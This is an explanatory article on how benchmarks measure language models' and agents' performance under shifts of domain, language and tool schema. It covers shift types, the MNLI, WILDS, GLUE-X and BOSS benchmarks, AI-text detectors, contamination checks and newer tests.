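# Distribution shift benchmarks for language models and agents: changes of domain, language and tools

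## What a distribution shift benchmark measures

A distribution shift benchmark tests how well a machine learning model performs on data that differ in a specified way from the data used in its training or earlier tests. The classical test leaves out such differences. A researcher shuffles one collection of examples, trains the model on most of it and tests it on the rest, so a high score shows that the model can handle more examples of the same kind. In use, language models, the systems behind chatbots, may also have to handle text from a new domain, text in another language, and new or altered software tools.

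Suppose an online shop runs a support agent, a language model that can use software tools as well as write replies. Its developer fine-tuned a general-purpose model (trained it further) on past requests, all in English, with a fixed set of tools, including `modify_order`. The agent gets 80 in 100 new English requests of the same kind right. It then meets three changes, though in each case the shop wants the same thing done as before, such as changing a delivery address. A letter from a customer's lawyer quoting the contract of sale is a domain shift, in which the source, topic or style of the text changes but the task stays the same. A message from another customer in Swahili is a cross-lingual shift. Renaming `modify_order` to `orders.update` is a schema shift, named after the tool schema, the machine-readable description that gives the model a tool's name, purpose and arguments.

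### What can change in the data

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a probability distribution over pairs of an input X (here the customer's message) and a correct output Y (the action it calls for). Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write P_tr(X, Y) for the distribution behind the training data and P_te(X, Y) for the one behind the test data. If the two are equal, the test is in-distribution (ID). If they differ, there is a distribution shift and the test is out-of-distribution (OOD). This definition is very broad, so benchmark designers have to specify which shift they are testing. Yu and colleagues add that no model can generalize to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and that a single model will struggle to handle all the reasonable shifts.

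The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, uses the factors to separate three cases:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. Lawyers' letters replace chatty messages, but a request for a refund is still a request for a refund.
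- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. After a faulty batch, refund requests go from a tenth of the traffic to half of it, in the same words as ever.
- Concept shift, or concept drift: P(Y | X) changes and P(X) does not. The shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, and a message that used to earn a refund now earns a refusal.

Papers name these shifts inconsistently. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives "prior probability shift" and "prevalence shift" as other terms for label shift. More confusingly, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a large review of language processing research, uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y | X), which most others call concept shift, and has no category for changes in label frequencies.

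The cases also overlap. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, which is a label shift because more people have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. P(Y | X) also changes, since a given cough is now more likely to mean pneumonia. This happens only when the input doesn't fully determine the label. When it does, covariate shift and label shift can occur together, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains.

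Researchers commonly treat a change of domain as covariate shift, which seems mostly fair, but Hupkes and colleagues give a counterexample: "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. They describe how adding the domain to the input, so that the model sees "mascara review: it doesn't run", turns this concept shift back into a covariate shift. The type of shift caused by the renamed tool also depends on what the input X includes. If X is only the customer's message, the correct output for the same X changes from a call to `modify_order` to a call to `orders.update`. If X also includes the tool list, as it does for any real agent, the input changes, but the rule "use the tool that fits" still holds. The switch to Swahili is an intermediate case. The right action for a Swahili request is the same as for its English translation, but if the agent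 must also reply in Swahili, its output changes too. Hupkes and colleagues classify work on new language pairs as "full shift", in which both factors change.

### The parts of a benchmark and the gap

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents an early text benchmark. In one experiment, the system under test was BERT, an early pretrained language model, trained on sentence pairs from telephone conversations. The task was to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate, for instance whether the first implies the second. The reference set contained other telephone pairs, and two shifted sets contained pairs from letters and from face-to-face conversations. The scoring rule was accuracy, and BERT scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

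The last part is the comparison, for which there are two common formulas:

generalization gap = reference score − shifted score

relative drop = (reference score − shifted score) ÷ reference score

For BERT the gap is −0.9 percentage points on letters and 0.6 on face-to-face talk. The negative gap means that BERT scored higher on the letters than on familiar text, but the letters may have been easier. With 1,000 independent items in each set and scores near 80%, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.8 points, so a single gap of BERT's size could easily be due to chance. Other models in the same study had far larger gaps. An LSTM, an older type of network, lost over 35% on a sentence similarity task when the text changed.

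The absolute gap and the relative drop can rank agents differently. Suppose agent A scores 80% on English requests and 60% on Swahili ones, while agent B scores 50% and 35%. A's gap is 20 points and its relative drop is 20/80, or 25%. B's gap is 15 points and its relative drop is 15/50, or 30%. B looks more robust by gap and A by relative drop, but A scores higher in both languages. The Swahili score is more useful than either measure for choosing an agent to serve Swahili-speaking customers.

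The scoring rule usually gets the least attention of the five parts because researchers mostly reuse the in-distribution (ID) metric for domain shifts, as *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found. Researchers must still choose how to combine scores. Yu and colleagues distinguish datasets that report the mean over all shifted examples from datasets that report the score of the worst group. An agent that is excellent in nine languages and useless in the tenth could have a high mean but would have a very low worst-group score. Scoring requires correct answers for the shifted set. Without them, researchers can only predict the score, for example from the model's confidence, which is less reliable.

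### Where a shift lies and where it comes from

Hupkes and colleagues created the GenBench taxonomy because studies of generalization differed so much in design that they were hard to compare. It classifies an experiment along five axes: the motive for running it, the type of generalization (such as across domains, languages or tasks), the type of shift in the statistical sense above, the source of the shift, and its locus, meaning the stages of training and testing between which the shift occurs.

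The locus matters because a language model learns in stages. Pretraining uses a large, general collection of text, and fine-tuning, if there is any, uses a smaller set of task examples. If the shop fine-tunes its agent on English requests and tests it on Swahili ones, the shift lies between fine-tuning and test, and the shop can inspect both sets of requests. If the shop only gives instructions to a ready-made model, any shift lies between pretraining and test. There may be none, since the pretraining text may have included plenty of Swahili. GenBench also has categories for models trained in a single stage, for a shift between pretraining and fine-tuning followed by an ordinary test, and for experiments with shifts at several points.

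Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers. In most of them, the shift was between the training or fine-tuning data and the test data. The researchers also needed a category for "assumed" shifts, where a paper presents its test data as different but nobody has checked. The share of assumed shifts had been growing, which they attributed to large training collections that outsiders cannot examine.

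The taxonomy formalizes the source of a shift with a property τ of each example, such as its length, date or topic, and a rule that assigns examples to training or test according to τ. In a natural shift, the experimenter controls neither the data nor the rule. The lawyers' letters and the chat messages, for example, come from different places. Almost half of the experiments used natural shifts. In a split by design, the data are natural but the experimenter picks the rule, for instance training on short messages and testing on long ones. In a generated shift, either the training or the test data are natural and someone constructs the other set, often to break a shortcut that models seem to rely on. Both sets can also be artificial, as in 11% of the experiments.

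It is hard for a benchmark to be both controlled and realistic. Legal letters differ from chat messages in vocabulary, length, formality and probably in what their writers want, so if a model performs worse on one than the other, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. An artificial dataset can isolate a single property, but it is less clear how well the results apply to real customers. Hupkes and colleagues found that more than 20% of the studies with a practical motive used artificial splits or wholly artificial data, and they doubted how far such results could inform practice.

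### What happens in a tool call

For agents, the input is more than a piece of text, and a shift can enter at several points. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of an open standard for connecting models to tools, describes the exchange with a weather tool:

1. The harness, the code around the model, fetches the list of tools. Each entry has a name (`get_weather`), a description in plain language, and a schema for the arguments, here a single required string named `location`.
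2. The model reads this list along with the user's request.
3. The model writes a call, consisting of the tool's name and the arguments: `get_weather`, with "New York" as the location.
4. The harness sends the call to the server that runs the tool, and the server returns a result, such as 72°F and partly cloudy.
5. The model reads the result and writes either a reply or another call.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes much the same loop and adds that, in step 2, OpenAI's software inserts the tool descriptions into the model's standing instructions in a syntax the model was trained on. An agent benchmark therefore scores a model together with its harness, and one harness may present the same tool in a more familiar way than another.

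| Part of the exchange | Domain shift | Cross-lingual shift | Schema shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Same | Usually same | New names, descriptions, arguments or grouping |
| User's request | New topic, vocabulary or style | New language | Same |
| Correct call | Same tool, perhaps unusual values | Same tool, but values may need translating | Same action in a different form |
| Result | May contain unfamiliar text | Often still in the original language | Format may change |
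| Reply | Same task | Usually in the user's language | Same |

A schema shift can change only the form of a tool interface. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a program to rewrite the schema of a tool that modifies orders. The program renames the tool or merges it with others into one large tool, with an extra argument that selects the operation. A decoder translates every call back into the original action, and a validator confirms that the schemas are equivalent, meaning that the same actions remain possible and lead to the same final states. Liu and colleagues also hold the tasks and the scorer fixed, so they can attribute a drop in success to the interface. This comparison is much more tightly controlled than one between legal letters and chat messages.

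Suppose the shop's agent still calls the tool by its old name, `modify_order`, after the renaming. Under the protocol, the server returns an "Unknown tool" error. The harness may pass that error on to the model but does not have to. According to the specification, models recover from such errors less often than from, say, an error about a badly formatted date. Whether the agent gets a second try therefore depends partly on how the harness handles the error.

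Tool interfaces do change while systems that depend on them are in use. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol dropped sessions, which had tied a series of requests together (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server with a shopping cart can no longer use the connection to identify whose cart it is. The specification's recommended solution is for the server to issue an identifier that the model must pass from one call to the next, which adds an argument to the tool schema.

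### Getting it right and noticing the change

Everything so far concerns generalization, which is whether the system's answers stay correct after a shift. Detection, a separate ability, is noticing that an input is unusual, so that the system can decline to answer or call a human. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that a dependable system needs both.

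Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on movie reviews could detect text from other sources. They flagged any text that a classifier labeled with low confidence, and set the threshold so that 95% of the outside text was flagged. They then measured the share of ordinary reviews that were flagged by mistake. For models without pretraining, this false alarm rate was close to 100% when the outside text was a collection of newsgroup posts about computers, motorcycles and space. Pretrained models did better but still did not separate the two kinds of text cleanly.

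Confidence is an indirect signal of shift. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane with full confidence, because its training never required it to learn what distinguishes airplanes. Some shifts also don't change the inputs at all. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports an experiment on models for tabular data. When the researchers permuted the correct labels and left the inputs alone, accuracy collapsed, but an input-based detector stayed at its baseline. When they changed the label frequencies instead, accuracy barely changed, but the detector responded wherever the inputs had shifted. Such a detector responds to changes in the inputs, whether or not they reduce accuracy, so it would miss the shop's new return policy.

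Ordinary code can detect schema shifts exactly, which is unusual among distribution shifts. A harness can compare today's tool list with yesterday's, and the protocol includes a notice that servers can send when the list changes. The hard part is using the new tool correctly. With text, it may be hard even to decide which unusual inputs the system should handle. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about this. Some hold that a model should generalize to every covariate shift, while others hold that certain inputs are so degraded that the task no longer makes sense and the model should reject them. The support agent should clearly answer a refund request in Swahili, but perhaps not a lawyer's threat to sue. A detection score alone cannot show which inputs the agent should answer. An agent that passed every Swahili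 message, and no English one, to a human colleague would have a perfect detection score without resolving any Swahili requests itself.

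## New text domains when the training set is known

The classic test for domain shift uses two datasets for the same task. A researcher fine-tunes a model on the first, scores it on held-out examples from the same source, and then scores it unchanged on the second. For example, an online shop could train a small classifier to sort chat messages into complaints, questions and orders, then test it on letters. The researcher can inspect the fine-tuning data, but the test doesn't account for the pretraining data. This omission was easier to defend when models could do few tasks without fine-tuning.

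### From MNLI to GLUE-X

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built the comparison between familiar and new genres into a single dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI. It contains 433,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Hendrycks and colleagues later tested BERT on the same task. The first sentences come from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The training set and the matched test set cover five of these genres, and the mismatched test set covers the other five.

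The two sets were about equally hard for the best baseline, which got 72.3% of matched pairs right and 72.1% of mismatched ones. Williams and colleagues expected the gap to grow as models learned to fit the training genres better. In a competition held the same year, no system's gap exceeded one point, and several systems did slightly better on the unfamiliar genres (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017, *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*). Nangia and colleagues suggested that the systems had learned fairly general representations of meaning. Another possible reason is that the shift was small. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of every pair under similar instructions in all ten genres, so half of each input came from much the same source. The same baseline scored only 60.7% on an older dataset built from image captions, where a model trained on captions scored 86.7%.

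Hendrycks and colleagues extended the procedure to seven datasets in 2020. They split some by metadata, such as restaurant reviews by cuisine, and paired others with a similar dataset from elsewhere. No pretrained model lost more than three points when the cuisine changed. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more pretraining data, lost only 2.8 points between short film reviews by critics and long ones by amateurs, while an LSTM trained on the long reviews lost 26 points on the short ones. Pretraining did not prevent every large drop, however. On a task that asks how similar two sentences are, RoBERTa lost 16 points between two collections of news sentences. In another pairing, most models scored lower on Daily Mail articles than on CNN articles whichever of the two they had trained on, which suggests that the Daily Mail questions were harder.

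With pretrained models, then, a benchmark of new domains could easily show no gap at all. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, made a large gap their first criterion for including a dataset. They moved Amazon reviews split by product category, one of the shifts that Hendrycks and colleagues had used, to an appendix on shifts that cause no drop. Most of the ten datasets they kept contain images, but three contain text or code:

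- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic. The score is the worst result over comments that mention any of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim or female.
- Amazon asks for the star rating of a review by someone whose reviews are not in the training set. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rather than the average.
- Py150 asks for the next token in a Python program from a code repository that is not in the training set. The score counts only class and method names.

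Koh and colleagues describe the data as a mixture of domains, P = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of domain d and q_d is its share. In domain generalization, none of the test domains occur in training. In subpopulation shift, all of them do, but in different shares. CivilComments is a subpopulation shift task, and the Amazon task combines the two kinds of shift. A follow-up, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), acknowledges that its text datasets, CivilComments and Amazon, concern subpopulations rather than a completely distinct domain. They could be used to test whether the shop's classifier fails certain customers, but not how it would handle text from a distinct domain, such as a lawyer's letter.

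*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on text from entirely new sources. It kept the training data for eight tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks on which more than 20 models had overtaken the human baseline, and added 15 test sets. For example, a model trained on film reviews also had to classify reviews from Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. The 19 fine-tuned models in the main comparison had an average relative drop of 20%. The best, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6.

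Yang and colleagues also tested people on the shifted data, which few benchmarks do. Annotators read instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labeled 1,000 items from each new dataset. The human average fell from 87.1 to 80.1, a relative drop of 8%, compared with 16% for ELECTRA-large. Some of the models' loss is therefore probably due to test sets that are harder or less consistently labeled. The averages also depend heavily on one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On the new sentences for that task, ELECTRA-large scored 37.9 and people scored 59.0. Without it, the human lead over ELECTRA-large on the shifted sets shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.3.

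### The BOSS protocol

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, complained that earlier studies mostly used shifts that were too easy, and that Yang and colleagues had relied on popular datasets without a systematic way of choosing. They declined to use MNLI's mismatched set because it was too similar to the matched one. Their own benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training set and three shifted test sets. For sentiment analysis, which here means labeling a text as negative, neutral or positive, the selection went roughly as follows:

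1. Collect candidates. There were seven: two sets of Amazon reviews (a large one and a smaller one called DSC), Yelp reviews, two sets of film reviews (IMDb and SST), tweets from a competition called SemEval, and DynaSent, a set of sentences meant to be difficult for models.
2. Choose a large and diverse training set. The large Amazon set covers 29 groups of products. Yuan and colleagues kept reviews with one, three or five stars, treated these as negative, neutral and positive, and sampled 10,000 of each for training.
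3. Allow only one dataset per text source. This rules out DSC, which also comes from Amazon, and leaves room for only one of the two sets of film reviews.
4. Filter by meaning. A model called SimCSE turns texts into vectors that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. It gives each pair of datasets a similarity score, with 100 for identical sets, and candidates too close to the training set drop out.
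5. Prefer the largest drops. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained model with about 740 million parameters, on the training set and kept the test sets on which it did worst.

T5-large scored 90.94% on Amazon reviews. On the three remaining datasets, it scored 75.16% (SST), 49.90% (SemEval) and 47.38% (DynaSent), which is 16, 41 and 44 points lower. Random guessing among three equally common labels would get 33%.

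Part of the loss may come from the labels. A three-star review often mixes praise with complaint, whereas a neutral tweet may express no opinion at all. This would be a concept shift in addition to the change in text.

### Choosing tests that a model fails

Yuan and colleagues also published T5-large's scores on the candidates they rejected, so readers can calculate how much the selection enlarges the gap. In each of the following three tasks, they kept three of seven candidates.

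| Task and training set | Score on the training source | Mean gap, all seven candidates | Mean gap, the three chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection, Civil Comments | 87.2 | 14.9 | 23.8 |
| Language inference, MNLI | 89.4 | 26.5 | 43.9 |
| Question answering, SQuAD | 93.1 | 28.4 | 42.3 |

The chosen sets have gaps about one and a half times as large as those in the full pool. (In language inference the comparison is a little unfair, because two of the rejected sets have only two labels, which makes them easier to guess.) The final step accounts for just part of the increase. In toxicity detection, the four candidates left before that step had a mean gap of 19.5 points, but difficulty had already influenced the selection. Two of the candidates consisted of tweets, and Yuan and colleagues favored the one whose toxicity was implicit and so harder to detect.

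In question answering, this preference excluded a dataset that is close to a pure change of domain. SQuAD Shifts has the same kind of questions as SQuAD, about passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon. Its passages were the least similar to SQuAD's of all the candidates, as measured by SimCSE. T5-large scored 89.0 on it, only four points below its SQuAD score, and Yuan and colleagues rejected it as the least challenging shift.

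Yuan and colleagues did include AdvQA, for which people wrote questions designed to expose the weaknesses of models trained on SQuAD. The shift from SQuAD to AdvQA is real but involves little change of domain, since their passages have a similarity score of 96. The filter in step 4 should have removed AdvQA, but Yuan and colleagues exempted it because it was built from SQuAD and would naturally resemble it. They also exempted WANLI, which derives from MNLI (score 85), and AdvCivil, which they made by adding typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments (score 95). Yet they dropped two other toxicity sets as too similar, with scores of 80 and 76.

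DynaSent has a related problem. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as built adversarially from examples that models trained on standard sentiment data might get wrong. *DynaSent* (2020) reports that the training data of a model used to build it included Amazon and Yelp reviews. T5-large, trained on Amazon reviews, would therefore very likely struggle with it. People can still agree on the answers, since the estimated human score on the first of the two rounds is about 88.

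At least four of BOSS's 15 shifted test sets (DynaSent, AdvCivil, AdvQA and the language inference set ANLI) are adversarial. In their survey of out-of-distribution evaluation, Li and colleagues treat adversarial robustness and domain generalization as separate lines of research. A developer who wants to know how a model performs on new domains should probably read these four scores separately from the rest.

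Yuan and colleagues defend BOSS on the grounds that robustness cannot be measured accurately without challenging shifts. This is a good argument when the aim is to compare training methods. T5-large scored 89.25% on the Yelp reviews, less than two points below its Amazon score, so even a method that eliminated the loss from domain shift would barely raise the Yelp score. But to estimate how much a model will lose in the next domain it meets, the easy shifts have to stay in the sample. The 2025 survey still recommends BOSS as a notable benchmark and presents the drop as evidence that a shift is challenging, without discussing how excluding easy shifts affects the average gap.

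### What BOSS found

Yuan and colleagues first asked whether a better score on the training source brings a better score elsewhere. They produced models of many different strengths by varying the model's size, the number of training examples, the number of training steps and the number of parameters they adjusted. They then plotted each shifted score against the reference score and found three patterns:

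- A straight rising line, the pattern known as accuracy on the line, appeared in sentiment analysis, in named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and so on) and in two of the three toxicity tests. In sentiment analysis there were really two lines. Most of the small models lay on a shallow one, while larger models followed a steeper one that began at about 85% on Amazon.
- A bent line appeared in question answering. The shifted score rose slowly at first and then quickly after a turning point. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first pick up shortcuts that work only on SQuAD, and learn the general task later.
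- A V shape appeared in language inference, where the shifted score fell before it rose. Here the suspected shortcut is counting the words that the two sentences share.

On AdvCivil, the exception, models that did better on Civil Comments did worse, perhaps because the added typos and distractions disrupted cues that the models relied on. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found in GLUE-X that in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores rose together on most tasks but moved in opposite directions on MRPC, a paraphrase task with a small test set.

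The evidence for the three patterns is weaker than it looks. Yuan and colleagues removed outlying points by hand to make the fitted lines clearer. The V on ANLI also spans less than ten percentage points, from about 28% to 38%, and guessing gives about 33%, so the V may reflect little more than slight differences in how the models failed.

The researchers then tested five methods meant to improve robustness. EDA makes small random edits to the training texts. FreeLB shifts the word vectors during training in the direction that increases the model's loss most. Focal loss gives more weight to hard examples, label smoothing trains the model to be less than fully confident, and the fifth method combines models in an ensemble to counter known shortcuts. FreeLB did best and helped on more than half of the datasets, but mostly by small amounts, such as from 47.4 to 47.9 on DynaSent. EDA reduced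 accuracy on MNLI itself from 89.4 to 65.6, and the ensemble lowered nearly every score. No method helped consistently across all the datasets of a task, so ordinary fine-tuning remained a strong baseline.

The last comparison was between fine-tuned models and large models that received only a prompt, meaning written instructions and sometimes a few solved examples. The sentiment results show why it drew a favorable conclusion about prompting:

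| Model | Amazon | SST | SemEval | DynaSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 90.9 | 75.2 | 49.9 | 47.4 |
| The same with FreeLB | 91.4 | 76.7 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 74.1 | 50.9 | 51.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, instructions only | 85.6 | 77.0 | 68.3 | 74.5 |

The prompted model scored lower than the fine-tuned ones on Amazon reviews but higher on all three shifted sets. Fine-tuning a model about four times as large barely helped. Yuan and colleagues concluded that developers with plenty of training data should fine-tune a small model for familiar inputs and prompt a large one for unfamiliar inputs.

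Across all five tasks, the evidence for the second half of that advice is weaker. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, given a few examples from the training source, beat the small fine-tuned models on nine of the 15 shifted sets. It won on all four adversarial sets but only five of the other 11. On named entity recognition, fine-tuning won on every shifted set, including legal documents and social media posts. The comparison also favors the prompted model, because Yuan and colleagues selected the test sets partly on the basis that a fine-tuned model, T5-large, failed on them.

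These large models date from 2022 and 2023, and developers have since replaced them. Yuan and colleagues also could not tell which of the 15 sets were new to the models, so some of the good scores may reflect memorization.

### Detectors of AI-written text in 2026

Researchers still use the classic procedure for specialized classifiers. In July 2026, Shen, Wang and colleagues applied it in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* to software that decides whether a person or a machine wrote a text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, which Hendrycks and colleagues had tested six years earlier, and found that it matched or beat most of the specialized detectors released with recent benchmarks. They then changed the test data in two ways.

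One method was to leave out a domain during training. The MAGE benchmark contains texts from ten domains, such as news summaries, restaurant reviews and short stories, with machine-written versions from 27 language models. Shen and colleagues trained on nine domains, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each domain. The pool of language models stayed the same, so only the topic and style changed. The other method was to test on a different benchmark, which can change both the domain and the language models.

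They report two metrics. The first, AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second is the share of machine texts the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of human texts. This is closer to what a school or a journal needs, because false accusations are harmful.

| Test of detectors trained on MAGE | AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% false alarms |
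|---|---|---|
| Same domains and language models | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| One domain left out, average of ten | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 0.931 | 52.9% |
| MIRAGE (five mixed domains) | 0.787 | 24.2% |
| FAID (academic texts) | 0.718 | 3.8% |
| HC3 (answers to questions), average of five domains | 0.988 | 89.6% |

On average, leaving out a domain lowered the score at the strict threshold by 21 points, but AUROC by only 0.05. Scores at that threshold ranged from 27.4% on one set of news summaries to 86.6% on posts from a debating forum, which is better than the reference score. Moving to another benchmark usually lowered scores more. However, this move may change the meaning of "machine-written" as well as the domain, because FAID includes texts that people and machines wrote together, and MIRAGE includes human texts that a model polished or rewrote.

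Moving to another benchmark does not always make the test harder. The detector did better on HC3 than on MAGE itself, even though both the domain and the source of the machine texts change, and Shen and colleagues introduce HC3 as a harder setting than leaving out a domain. HC3 is an early collection whose machine texts all come from ChatGPT, and its human and machine texts may simply be easy to tell apart.

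The most worrying result is the detector's overconfidence. Shen and colleagues pooled 10,000 texts from the ten left-out domains, half of them human. The detector gave 99.4% of the texts a probability of at most 5% or at least 95% of being machine-written, but it was right about only 69% of these. With a threshold of 95%, it would label 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) as machine-written. The figures for 1% false alarms do not show this problem because they assume a threshold chosen with labeled texts from the new domain.

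Training on several benchmarks together did not close the gap, but a few examples from the new domain helped somewhat. With ten labeled texts of each kind, an adapted detector caught 62.5% of machine texts at a 1% false alarm rate, up from 58.8%, and a weighted combination of the original and adapted detectors caught 69.0%. Shen and colleagues used a single random seed, so the smaller improvement could be partly luck. In a separate test on FAID, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.7% on academic texts to 72.7% on essays for an English exam. Additional training on essays from a released validation set raised it to 91.5%, but exam essays were then no longer a new domain.

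## New domains when the training data are not disclosed

Yuan and colleagues could call tweets OOD for T5-large because they had fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, but they could not say the same of the large models that they only prompted. Anyone who uses a ready-made model has this problem. The online shop's support agent, for example, may run on a model that was trained on much of the web, including legal letters, and whose developer does not publish the training data. Sharma and Chopra (2026) argue in *EsoLang-Bench* that we can call a test OOD for such a model only on the basis of public signs that similar data are rare.

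A model with undisclosed training data may have seen the test items themselves or many similar ones. A new contest problem, for example, can be absent from the training data but still resemble thousands of problems that are included. Testing on recent data and rewriting old questions mainly guard against memorized items. Choosing tasks that are rare everywhere, or training a model on a known dataset, can also show how well the model handles an unfamiliar kind of data.

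### Looking for contamination

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, can distort a generalization gap in either direction. Suppose a model would get 70% of unseen questions right on both the reference set and the shifted set, but has memorized the answers to 20% of the reference questions. Its reference score is then 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 76%, and a harmless shift appears to lower accuracy by six points. If the memorized answers are in the shifted set instead, they can hide a real drop in accuracy.

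Researchers have four main ways to look for it:

- They can search the training data for long runs of words from the test. This is the most direct method, but it requires access to the data and misses paraphrases and translations.
- They can give the model the first half of a test question and ask for the rest. An exact completion is good evidence of memorization, but a model can benefit from text that it cannot recite.
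- They can compare orderings, as Oren and colleagues did in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (2024). The questions in a test file usually have no natural order, so a model that has never seen the file should find the published order no more probable than a shuffled one. If the published order beats 99 random shuffles, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100. The method needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which many providers withhold, and it only catches copies that keep the order.
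- They can compare a public test with a private one. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* describes a private set of questions that serves to measure overfitting to the exam's 2,500 public ones. A lower private score suggests contamination only if the two sets are equally hard, and testing a hosted model means sending the private questions to its provider.

A model with a search tool can also find answers during the test. Scale AI flagged questions that a model got right with search and wrong without it, checked them by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

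A negative result from any of these checks is weak evidence that a test is uncontaminated. Many benchmark designers therefore try to make contamination unlikely from the start.

### Questions newer than the model

A model cannot have memorized a question that nobody had written when its developer collected the training data. LiveCodeBench applies this idea to programming contests. It regularly adds new problems, each with a release date, so researchers can score a model only on problems released after its training cutoff. In an early analysis, DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems released in September 2023 or later than on older ones. Jain, Han and colleagues, who created the benchmark, took this as a sign that the older problems had leaked into the training data.

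A drop at the cutoff could also mean that the newer problems are harder. An older model, whose cutoff precedes both periods, can help separate difficulty from contamination. Suppose the model under test solves 70% of the earlier problems and 55% of the later ones, while the older model solves 50% and 45%. The older model can't have memorized either group, so about five of the 15 points probably come from difficulty, and the other ten are better evidence of contamination. This comparison assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by about the same number of points.

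Release dates are an imperfect guide to whether a test problem is new to a model. A developer may add later data in a final stage of training, and a new contest problem may be a light revision of an old one. This month's new problems can also be in next year's training data. If the test replaces them with newer ones, scores from different months come from different sets of problems. On questions about recent events, a low score may simply mean that the model lacks the facts.

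Even without contamination, results on problems from after the cutoff provide little evidence about distribution shift, because those problems are mostly of a familiar kind and so test in-distribution performance. Last month's letters from lawyers could give the shop a more relevant test, since it has never published them and they come from the domain it cares about.

### Old questions in new words

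If a model has memorized a question, it should do worse when the question is changed. The best-known experiments to test this used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared models' scores on GSM8K and GSM1k, a set of new problems in the same style. According to Sharma and Chopra, some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Many of the strongest models of the time showed little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues' *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) instead turned GSM8K questions into templates so that a program could swap the names and numbers. Scores tended to fall when the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer.

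Only some of these changes test for memorization alone. A new name should make no difference to a model that can solve the problem, but a larger number makes the arithmetic harder, and an irrelevant clause makes the question longer and adds a distraction. Even when only the format changes, the result can be ambiguous. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which reordering the answer options lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by up to 13%. The models may have memorized which letter was correct, or they may have favored certain positions.

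*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested current models on variants of new questions. The exam consists of 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families, each with one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Google publishes only 112 of the prompts, to keep the rest out of training data.

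On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family of four prompts as passed only if the model answered each prompt correctly four times. By this measure, the top five passed an average of 85.8% of families. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and the weakest passed 18.6%.

If a model got each answer right with an independent probability of 97%, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The leading models passed many more, so their errors must cluster in certain prompts or families.

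The 85.8% combines two kinds of failure. A model can fail a family by answering a prompt correctly three times and wrongly the fourth, or by answering three prompts correctly every time and always failing a close variant. Kelly and colleagues also use a score that requires four correct answers to the same prompt. The drop from the single-try score to this one measures the effect of repetition, and the further drop to the family score measures the effect of adding the variants.

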